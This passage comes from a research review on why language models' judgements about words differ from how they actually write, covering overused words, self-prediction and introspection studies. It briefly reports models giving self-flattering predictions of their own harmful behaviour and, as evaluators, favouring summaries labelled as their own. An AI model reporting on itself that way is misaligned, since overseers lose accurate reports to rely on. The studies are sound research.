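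These increases were small, however, and ten of the twelve versions used the construction at most about half as often as people. In one family, leaving out answers that had hit the length limit turned the first increase into a decrease. In the preference data used to train two of the families, preferred answers contained the construction slightly more often than rejected ones, but no clear difference remained after adjusting for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text. The tests therefore don't explain why the commercial models use it so much.

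### Tracing favourite words to human feedback

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why models favour particular words, such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific English. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and cut each in half. They then had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves. Each version produced more than two million words on the same topics.

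The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's, while "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

The ranking within the list is less reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million in a collection of this size means only one or two uses, so a few more can produce a very large percentage increase. "Radar" ranks seventh, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model used the word. The post-trained version had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause, and they ran an experiment to test whether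 human raters prefer the words.

They gave each word a score based on its increase:

word score = (rate after post-training − rate before) ÷ rate before ÷ 10

A text's score is the sum of the scores of its words. "Nuanced" scores about 8.3 and "underscore" about 2.8. The post-trained Llama wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, and Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained notorious words such as "realm". They then chose 30 pairs of versions with the same content and similar length but very different scores. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

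The raters came from African, Asian and other countries where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. The raters preferred the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. They preferred it 54.5% of the time in pairs without "nuanced" but only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained that word, which suggests that a word models conspicuously favour can put raters off.

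Juzek and Ward report the overall preference as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person contributed up to 20. They also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but the test they report from it compares 52.4% with zero, when it should compare it with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the result, which is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

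The comparison of the two Llama versions is therefore good evidence that post-training increased the use of these words, but the rating experiment is only weak evidence of why.

### What models say about their favourite words

No published experiment appears to have asked a model to name or rate the words it overuses and then counted those words in the same model's prose. So it seems nobody has properly tested whether a chatbot that says it avoids "delve" still uses it, or whether the words it lists as favourites are the ones it overuses. Even word counts are scarce for the newest models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few measurements that would allow a fair comparison of current releases.

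A model could correctly name "delve" as a word it favours just by repeating its training text, because people have written so much about chatbots' use of the word. "Plea" would be a more informative test, because Gemma 3 uses it heavily in poems and other models hardly use it. If only Gemma 3 named "plea", the answer would at least be specific to the model.

Researchers have more often tested what happens when a user tells a model to avoid something. This comes close to testing whether a model keeps a promise, since a chatbot usually agrees to follow such an instruction. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports the number of em dashes (—) per 1,000 words under three sets of instructions. Markdown is a notation for headings, bold text and lists.

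| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 |
| No Markdown formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 |
| No Markdown formatting and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 |

GPT-4.1 used about two-thirds fewer em dashes with both restrictions than with neither, and DeepSeek V3 used about four-fifths fewer. A 500-word answer from GPT-4.1 would still contain about two em dashes on average after the user had asked for none. Both models are well behind current ones, so these rates may not apply to the chatbots people use today.

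Naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found this effect in some of the 2,500 prompts it tested, all with one-word answers, such as a request for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Such prompts are harder to obey than a request about style, though, because "Paris" has no everyday synonym, whereas a comma or a full stop can usually replace an em dash.

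Models also don't reliably follow broader instructions about style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using feedback the students had received from an expert. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40% to 87% and cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. When the students revised their own essays after the same feedback, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Instructions can also affect wording they don't mention. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that models told to be honest used "rather than" more often.

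A model that uses one expression less may use a similar one more. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a review, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Nobody had told it to avoid either, and it seldom swapped one for the other within a sentence. Still, the two together became more common, so counting only "rather than" would have given a false impression of improvement. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that lists of banned words can change the surface of a text without improving the choices behind it.

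### Why single judgements miss an excess

A model could answer every question about a word correctly and still overuse it. Suppose that "pivotal" and "important" would both fit in 1,000 places in a model's answers. People would write "pivotal" in one of those places (0.1%), but the model writes it in 20 (2%). The word is acceptable in all 20 sentences, so the model would be right to approve each one, but those judgements don't show that it uses the word 20 times as often as people do.

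A forced choice between the two words wouldn't reveal the excess either. Suppose that in each of 1,000 places the model gives "pivotal" a probability of 2% and "important" 98%, and that it recommends "important" whenever somebody asks. Its judgements then agree with the direct measure on every item, which counts as perfect consistency, but sampling will still produce "pivotal" about 20 times.

The excess shows up only in a comparison of many texts, so somebody who reads one answer will probably not notice it. If each answer has five places where "pivotal" would fit, about 10% of the model's answers will contain the word, compared with 0.5% of similar texts by people.

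Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures: the share of answers that contain an expression, and the share that contain at least one unneeded use of it. In the invented example, the second measure could be zero because the word suits every sentence it appears in, so the problem would show only when the first measure is compared with the human rate.

A model can therefore approve every use of "pivotal" and still state, without contradiction, that it overuses the word. Similarly, an editor can accept each exclamation mark in a letter and still think there are too many.

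Small rates add up quickly in the papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. In the ordinary sample from 2026, one was annoyed by 11.5% of uses and the other by 8.3%. For 2019, the figures were 1.6% and zero. They had expected the recent uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general.

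If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, independently of the others, then for a paper with k uses

P(at least one annoying use) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The median 2026 paper contains six uses. If each has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52%. Across all the 2026 papers, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% contain a use that would annoy the first reader and 42% contain one that would annoy the second. A reader can accept about nine uses in ten and still find something irritating in half of the papers. Raters who compare answers during post-training never see such totals. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason for the overuse.

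The two readers also disagreed about which uses were annoying. The first objected to 91 and the second to 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Deleting every use that annoyed the first reader would leave 47 of the 66 that annoyed the second.

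## Whether a model has special access to its own word choices

A model that correctly names a word it overuses may still lack privileged access to its own wording, meaning knowledge that an equally informed outsider wouldn't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them.

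To test whether a language model has special access to its own word choices, it is natural to compare its predictions of them with those of another model that has the same information. Accurate predictions alone don't show special access, because the other model might predict the choices equally well.

Some researchers use a looser standard. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this standard, someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever is introspecting. They require a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The stricter standard suits questions about wording,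 because there is no special reason to ask a model about itself if an outsider can answer equally well.

They tested the looser definition on its own example, in which a model writes a sentence and then reports whether its temperature (the setting that controls how random its sampling is) is high or low. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. This was a hard test, though, because the software applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model may have no internal trace of it to report.

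### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Song and colleagues had already applied the stricter standard to grammar in their study of 21 open-weight models, where they found the low kappas mentioned earlier. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and were not trained for the task.

The researchers started with 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from a standard test set called BLiMP and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Many pairs were too easy to be useful, because if every model favours the same sentence by either method, the results can't show whether a model has access to its own probabilities or only a knowledge of English. For the main analysis, the researchers therefore kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

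They measured each model's direct preference between the two sentences and its judged preference under eight prompts, three of which asked what the model itself would produce.

Models below 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by probability than when asked, while the reverse was true of larger models. On the 294 pairs, the correlation between a model's judged and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, partly because these were the contested pairs. On the full set, the correlations for the OLMo models averaged about 0.36.

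A weak correlation doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than they match other models'. Song and colleagues therefore correlated each model's judged preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. Even without privileged access, they expected a model's judgements to match its own preferences somewhat better, because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore tested whether the advantage was larger than similarity could explain.

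### The regression, with two models

They measured similarity by correlating two models' direct preferences, so a model's similarity to itself is 1. Their regression for the 294 pairs, with rounded coefficients, is

expected correlation = 0.032 + 0.103 × similarity + adjustment

The adjustment is 0 for a model paired with itself, 0.004 for the same model trained from a different random seed, 0.020 for a base model and its post-trained version, 0.052 for other models in the same family, and 0.050 for unrelated models. Privileged access would make these adjustments negative, because a model's answers would fit other models' probabilities less well than similarity alone predicts.

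Take model A and an unrelated model B, with an invented similarity of 0.2. The expected correlations are

A's answers with A's probabilities: 0.032 + 0.103 × 1 = 0.135

A's answers with B's probabilities: 0.032 + 0.103 × 0.2 + 0.050 = 0.103

A's answers fit its own probabilities better than they fit B's, but the gap is smaller than the lower similarity alone predicts. The lower similarity would have reduced the fit between A's answers and B's probabilities to 0.053, and the actual fit is better. Privileged access would make the gap larger than predicted.

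This comparison assumes that the effect of similarity is linear up to 1, a value that only a model paired with itself is certain to reach. Comparing nearly identical models depends less on this assumption. OLMo's developers released versions of one model trained on the same data in different orders. Among the OLMo models, a model's answers correlated at 0.134 with its own probabilities and at 0.145 with those of the others. On all 1,048 pairs, the figures were 0.363 and 0.362. Neither difference was statistically significant.

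Comparing a model with a near-twin is fair but insensitive to small differences. Suppose model A's answers were only a noisy reading of its own probabilities, with which they correlate at 0.135. Their correlation with a twin's probabilities would then be 0.135 multiplied by the similarity between the two models. If that similarity were 0.95, the correlation would be 0.128, and the experiment could easily miss the difference of 0.007.

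Unrelated models provide stronger evidence against that explanation. For model B, the same calculation gives 0.135 × 0.2 = 0.027, far below the 0.103 from the regression. The answers therefore seem to depend mostly on something all the models share, such as knowledge of which sentence is grammatical. The model's own probabilities might still have an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

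### Next words, and what the experiment leaves out

Judging grammar might require an unusually demanding kind of self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues ran a second experiment on choosing the next word. It used four sets of 1,000 items, and each item had two possible endings. The first set came from Wikipedia ("proposing marriage" or "proposing fielder") and the second from news published after the models' training. The third was nonsense, made by replacing the words in the news sentences with others of the same part of speech, and the fourth was random words.

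The last two sets have no sensible answer, so models can't agree just because they are all correct. That should make self-knowledge easier to see. But after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers still fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted other models' probabilities. Larger models' answers tracked both their own and other models' probabilities more closely.

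This is a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models, which they didn't test, might behave differently. The OLMo twins were also base models, which had not been trained to answer questions. When the researchers looked only at models with at least 70 billion parameters, some of the adjustments for the grammar pairs became slightly negative, as expected if models have privileged access, but none was significant.

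The main analysis also averages over all eight grammar prompts, although only three were about the model itself. A model can properly answer "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" from its knowledge of grammar, without using its own probabilities. Neither experiment offered a choice between two acceptable variants. "Marriage" and "fielder" aren't interchangeable in the way that "congressman" and "congressperson" are, so a model could have some access to its stylistic preferences that these items wouldn't reveal.

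### Training a model to predict itself

The best-known positive result comes from models trained to predict their own responses. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B further training (fine-tuning) on about 30,000 questions about the models' own hypothetical responses. One question gives the text "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". Asking for a character prevents the model from getting the answer right by just continuing the text.

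The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of text. Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap.

If a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer should be "a" 70% of the time. Training Llama to predict its own answers reduced its average error in estimating such proportions from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each question, so they couldn't have taught Llama how often it would give the alternatives.

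Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model very similar to Llama, trained on the same facts, might have predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicted itself, by working out what it would write in Llama's place. Binder and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their result shows that Llama has an advantage over a dissimilar model, which is a weaker finding than an advantage over a similar one.

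The ability they found also doesn't extend far into a text. Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the third word of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model internally simulates the start of its response and then reads the requested property from it, which could work for the next word but not for a paragraph the model hasn't yet written. Llama also had no advantage in predicting one of its broader habits, whether it would give in to a sceptical user. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

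Recent reviews treat the question as unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this experiment with Song and colleagues' and calls the overall evidence mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often can't settle the question, and that researchers need evidence of the internal process that produced them.

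Researchers can look for evidence of special access by inserting an activity pattern into a model, such as the one associated with writing in capitals, and asking the model whether it detects anything. But a model that detects the inserted pattern may still be unable to identify which of two words it normally writes.

### Describing a habit after learning it

Models can sometimes describe a habit they learned only from examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Song and colleagues mention another case, in which a model trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

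The first of these accounts treats such descriptions as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the models' original training text may already have linked unsafe code with descriptions of danger. If so, training on one could make the other more likely without the model examining itself.

A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, also described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights, for example by giving one attribute of an option more importance than another. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from their original training text.

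In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word inside the model. The training examples paired requests for "a [new word] answer" with replies that had a particular quality, such as being one sentence long or showing a habit of word choice. The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant.

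They tested each description by using it as an instruction in place of the word. If the description produces similar replies, it has captured something about the word's effect. They scored this as

share of effect reproduced = (result with description − ordinary result) ÷ (result in training examples − ordinary result)

Averaged over seven qualities, the new words scored 92%, long descriptions 83%, and the model's first synonyms 25%. Some synonyms worked for no obvious reason. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant a single-sentence answer, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to four, so the effect wasn't limited to Gemma.

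One of the seven invented words stood for answers that used "like" very often. In the training examples, "like" made up 9.0% of all words, compared with 0.3% in Gemma's ordinary replies. The new word reproduced this fully, but the model could hardly describe it:

| Instruction | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| The new word | 103% |
| Long description | 32% |
| "single" | 5% |
| "solitary" | 2% |
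| "isolated" | 1% |
| "lone" | 1% |

Before training, Hewitt and colleagues set the new word's numbers to those of the word "single". Gemma's synonyms therefore reflected those starting numbers rather than the habit the numbers produced after training.

Even the 32% may have little to do with Gemma's self-knowledge. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long description by condensing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in those answers. If so, Gemini found a habit in Gemma's prose that Gemma itself failed to name.

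The better results for other qualities show that Gemma could often describe what a new word did. They don't establish privileged access, because the test checks whether a description works but not whether an outsider who had read the training examples could have written one that worked as well.

### Recognising its own prose

A model might be able to recognise its own style without being able to describe it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from people's but not from those of the other two models. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy.

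Recognition was much weaker when the models were shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing, and it classified almost all the summaries, including its own, as written by someone else. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites a later study in which ten models rarely did better than chance at recognising their own text.

A model can recognise its own text without privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar cite work in which separate programs identified the source of a text with high accuracy, and a model that recognises its own summary may be using the same visible features as those programs. To show privileged access, the model would have to recognise its summaries more accurately than an outsider that had read just as many of them.

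In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the models also tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and of people, and fine-tuning that improved self-recognition strengthened this preference. To that extent, their judgements matched their own way of writing, but the match wasn't due to wording alone. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels on one of the two sets of summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own.

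### One response or a general tendency

A model that correctly predicts which word it would write in one response may still misjudge whether it overuses a word such as "pivotal", since overuse is a tendency across thousands of responses.

Blandfort and Pawar tested general tendencies in nine models from six laboratories, including three frontier models released in 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. None concerned wording, so they are only indirectly relevant here.

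For each evaluation, the study measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, asked the model to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. The controls included asking the same question about AI systems in general and using other models' predictions about themselves.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
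|---|---|
| The model about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |

The test items helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

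Self-predictions contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models lacked. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this might reflect a better reading of the test items rather than self-knowledge. The clearest effect of the word "you" was to make predictions more flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general.

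They also gave four open-weight models the kind of training Binder and colleagues used. The table's second column shows how accurately the models predicted single responses on new material. The third shows the correlation between their self-reports and their measured behaviour across situations. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | Single responses | General tendencies |
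|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training taught the models to predict single responses but barely changed their knowledge of general tendencies. Training directly on measured rates helped with the tendency in the training data, but it also changed the behaviour the model was learning to describe, and the improvement didn't extend consistently to the other evaluations.

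Blandfort and Pawar's explanation, which they label a hypothesis, is that a model asked about its next response can compute that response internally, so training only has to teach the model to report it. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model does something across many situations, such as how often it uses "pivotal" in its prose. On their account, a model could learn to predict correctly that its next word will be "important" and still have no internal way to tell that it writes "pivotal" twenty times as often as people do.

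## Why judgement and use come apart

Researchers have proposed several causes for the mismatch, and each would produce a different pattern. If models find questions about words hard to answer, the mismatch should shrink as models improve. If answering a question about a word and writing a news report call for different styles, the mismatch should appear mainly where those styles differ. More than one cause may contribute, and few studies have tested them against each other.

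### Answering takes more than knowing the language

Developmental psychologists distinguish what a child knows from the skills the child needs to show it on a test. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When asked which of two sentences is more grammatical, a model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and connect the result to the digit "1" or "2". It can fail at any of these steps even if it has learned the grammar. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models most.

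In two of their four tasks, Hu and Frank compared prompted answers with probabilities. In one, the model predicted the last word of a short passage, either directly or in answer to a question about the most likely next word. The other used minimal pairs. The remaining two tasks were puzzles, one about patterns of digits and one made up of trick questions. For these, Hu and Frank compared the answers the models wrote with the probabilities the models gave to a fixed set of answers.

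For tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds:

demand gap = log [d ÷ (1 − d)] − log [a ÷ (1 − a)]

Here d is accuracy with the less demanding method and a is accuracy with the more demanding one. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as larger than a rise from 50% to 55%, because it halves the errors.

The gap shrank with model size on every task except the trick questions, where the trend wasn't significant. It also shrank during training. In ten snapshots of OLMo 7B, the less demanding method revealed the model's abilities earlier in both word prediction and the digit puzzles.

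The grammar result had the weakest statistical support (p = 0.046). Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored barely above chance when asked for judgements, and there was only one Mistral model, so the trend comes mainly from Gemma and Llama 2.

These models have long been superseded, but newer ones show the same trend in accuracy. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, Chen and Jumelet found a gap of 47.3 percentage points for the 1B base version of Gemma 3 and 7.0 points for the 27B version. Since the direct measure can't exceed 100%, the 1B model's judgements were right at most 52.7% of the time, which is close to guessing.

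Task demands therefore explain much of the accuracy gap in small models. But these demands can only hide knowledge a model already has, so they don't explain why judgements are sometimes more accurate than probabilities, as Song and colleagues found in models with at least 70 billion parameters.

They also don't explain the low consistency. Suppose a model bases its answers on its own probabilities, and the difficulty of the question only adds random error. At worst, random error makes the answer a coin toss, so it should correct no more than about half of the wrong preferences. In the earlier invented example with a kappa of 0.25, the probabilities favoured the wrong sentence in 40 pairs, but the judgements were right on 27 of those. We would expect random error to correct 20 at most.

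The same reasoning applies whenever the two methods are equally accurate and both are right more than two-thirds of the time. Song and colleagues found low kappas in models that scored well with both methods, so the judgements probably draw on some information about grammar that the direct measure doesn't capture.

Another weakness is that Hu and Frank's idea of a demand is informal, as they acknowledge. Producing an answer is the more demanding task in their puzzles, but answering a question is the more demanding one in their grammar test. A researcher could therefore explain a gap in either direction by deciding afterwards that the task with the lower score was more demanding. The explanation is testable only if the researcher identifies the demand in advance.

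### A question about a word is a different context

In a model's training text, answers to the question "Is it 'less' or 'fewer'?" probably came from teachers, usage guides or people repeating a classroom rule. A match report in the same text shows how its writer used the words. A model that had learned both patterns well might recommend "fewer" when asked but write "less" in a match report, correctly reproducing a difference between the advice people give and the way they write.

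No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. If it is right, mismatches should be most common where usage guides and ordinary writing differ, and the model's advice should match the guides. Specifying the genre in the question should also bring the advice closer to the model's own writing.

There is good evidence that context affects a model's preference between two forms. Chen and Jumelet found that writing their introductory line in the language being tested, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), raised average direct accuracy by about two percentage points in both base and post-trained models, with larger gains in languages that have little text on the web. The line contained no information about the rule under test. In experiments by Watson and colleagues, models asked for "correct" language made choices closer to those they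 made under conservative prompts than under progressive ones.

Evidence about models' writing is less clear. Nieth and colleagues found that in academic writing, all their models used more split infinitives ("to boldly go") than people did, although school rules traditionally discourage them. They also found that in conversation, all the models used more "pied piping" than people did. Pied piping puts the preposition first, as in "To whom did you speak?", which school rules traditionally prefer to "Who did you speak to?"

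Nieth and colleagues didn't ask the models for advice on either construction, but both would make good tests. If the hypothesis is right, a model should advise against split infinitives even though it uses many of them.

Models also don't fully adapt their writing to the genre. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared how models and people express obligation. They differed most on "should", "have to", "had to" and contractions, which are typical of informal writing today, and less on "need to" and "cannot", which are common in instructions. In fiction, models used such expressions about as often as books from the middle and late twentieth century did, and less often than people writing today. The paper suggests that models have learned a formal style and carry it into other kinds of writing. If so, their writing may sometimes be closer to the usage guides than human writing is, which would make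 mismatches with their advice less common.

Context does not explain errors of agreement well. No usage guide recommends "the keys is", and no ordinary genre requires it, so "are" should be the usual form in both advice and writing. Yet Song and colleagues' test pairs included many basic points of grammar like this, and consistency was low.

### Post-training may change the writing but not the advice

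*The Deontic Gap* attributes part of the formal style to post-training, which may favour measured, advisory language. Post-training could also cause a mismatch more directly. When developers reward a model for answers that happen to contain "nuanced", the model may learn to use the word more. This doesn't necessarily teach it to say that it uses the word often, or to recommend the word when asked.

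If this explanation is right, a base model's advice should match its writing fairly well, and post-training should weaken that match by changing the writing more than the advice. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, post-training greatly increased a small Llama model's use of certain words. In Chen and Jumelet's study, it lowered direct accuracy but hardly changed the accuracy of judgements.

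But accuracy can stay stable while individual judgements change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Chen and Jumelet traced individual changes only for the direct measure, so their study doesn't show how many judgements changed.

Post-training can't be the only cause, because base models have a gap too. Across languages, the size of the gap before post-training correlated at 0.603 with its size afterwards. The gap also followed a similar pattern in different model families, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for the loss of direct accuracy. The gap therefore seems to depend partly on something models share before post-training, such as how much text they saw in each language.

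Further training can also change what a model says about itself. As the previous section described, models trained on examples of risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. But Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict their own responses didn't clearly improve their scores on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation. When a model's writing changes, its self-reports may therefore change to match for some habits and not for others.

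Because the developers hadn't published their methods, Chen and Jumelet couldn't identify which part of post-training caused the loss of accuracy. They recommend post-training copies of the same base model in different ways. If researchers also asked each copy for advice on wording, they could see directly whether advice and writing change together.

### Reading a word and producing it

A model answering a forced-choice question has both words in its prompt, but when it writes, it has to produce one of them itself. People also differ in how they understand and produce language. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 young children, who typically understood language before they could produce it.

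Most current language models process the prompt and generate the reply with the same parameters, so it is less obvious why their judgements should differ from their use. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) tested whether the role alone, writing or reading a text, affects the probabilities a model assigns to it. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token, up to 100 per poem. They then gave the model the same tokens after a different prompt and recorded the probabilities again.

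Some of the new prompts were other requests for a poem, such as "I would like you to write a poem about a hedgehog". Others presented the poem as something to evaluate, such as "Here is a poem about a hedgehog, please rate the poem". Marklová and colleagues never collected a rating, so the model's ability to answer questions couldn't affect the result.

For each poem, they calculated

distance = average of |p₀ − p₁| over all tokens

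where p₀ is a token's original probability and p₁ is its probability after the new prompt. With four writing prompts and three rating prompts, the average distance was about 0.019 between two writing prompts and 0.035 between a writing prompt and a rating prompt. The ratio was therefore about 1.8. (The first pair of prompts they compared gave a ratio of 3.5, but one of the distances in it was unusually small because the two writing prompts were nearly identical.) Four other open-weight models, three of them post-trained, had ratios of 1.5 to 2.1.

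The effect is consistent but small. The two sets of probabilities still correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 when the role changed, compared with about 0.99 or higher when only the wording of the request changed. Changing the role moved a token's probability by three and a half percentage points on average. A shift of that size could reverse a choice between words at 51% and 49%, but usually not between words at 90% and 10%. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how meaningful a difference of this size is.

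The distance was largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the poem grew longer, but a clear difference between the two kinds of prompt remained in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. If the same is true of other text, the role would matter most in short passages, such as the single sentences that researchers usually ask models to judge.

The experiment doesn't clearly separate the role from the context. The model is the author of a poem it is asked to write, but a request to rate a poem suggests that somebody else wrote it. The model may therefore have predicted a different kind of poem, as it would if the prompt had named another author. The experiment also didn't compare variants, so it doesn't show that a model would recommend one word and write another.

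Pasternak points out that prompted judgements differ from string probabilities in two ways: the prompt asks explicitly about language, and the sentence is part of the model's input rather than its output. He suggests that a model may use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce it, in which case neither measure would be the true one. To find out which difference matters, researchers could use prompts that contain the sentences but don't ask about language, such as programming tasks.

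If reading were easier than producing, models should judge better than they write. Most did in Sieker and Zarrieß's fruit stories, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better than they judged. Sieker and Zarrieß make no claim about the cause because they didn't examine the models' internal workings or training data. The explanation that judging and writing are different roles doesn't predict which one a model will do better, unless somebody specifies how the roles differ inside the model.

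### Having to choose without a preference

The last explanation is that researchers' questions cause some of the mismatches. A model with no real preference between "rather than" and "instead of" will still pick one in a forced choice, and the order of the options or a detail of the prompt may determine which. The researcher then records this as a preference, and also records a mismatch if the model uses the other phrase in its writing.

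In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this with moral values rather than words. They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each won to get the models' stated preferences. They then ranked the values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted to get the revealed preferences. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

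In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model.

Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings, which affected the correlation in different ways:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
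| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
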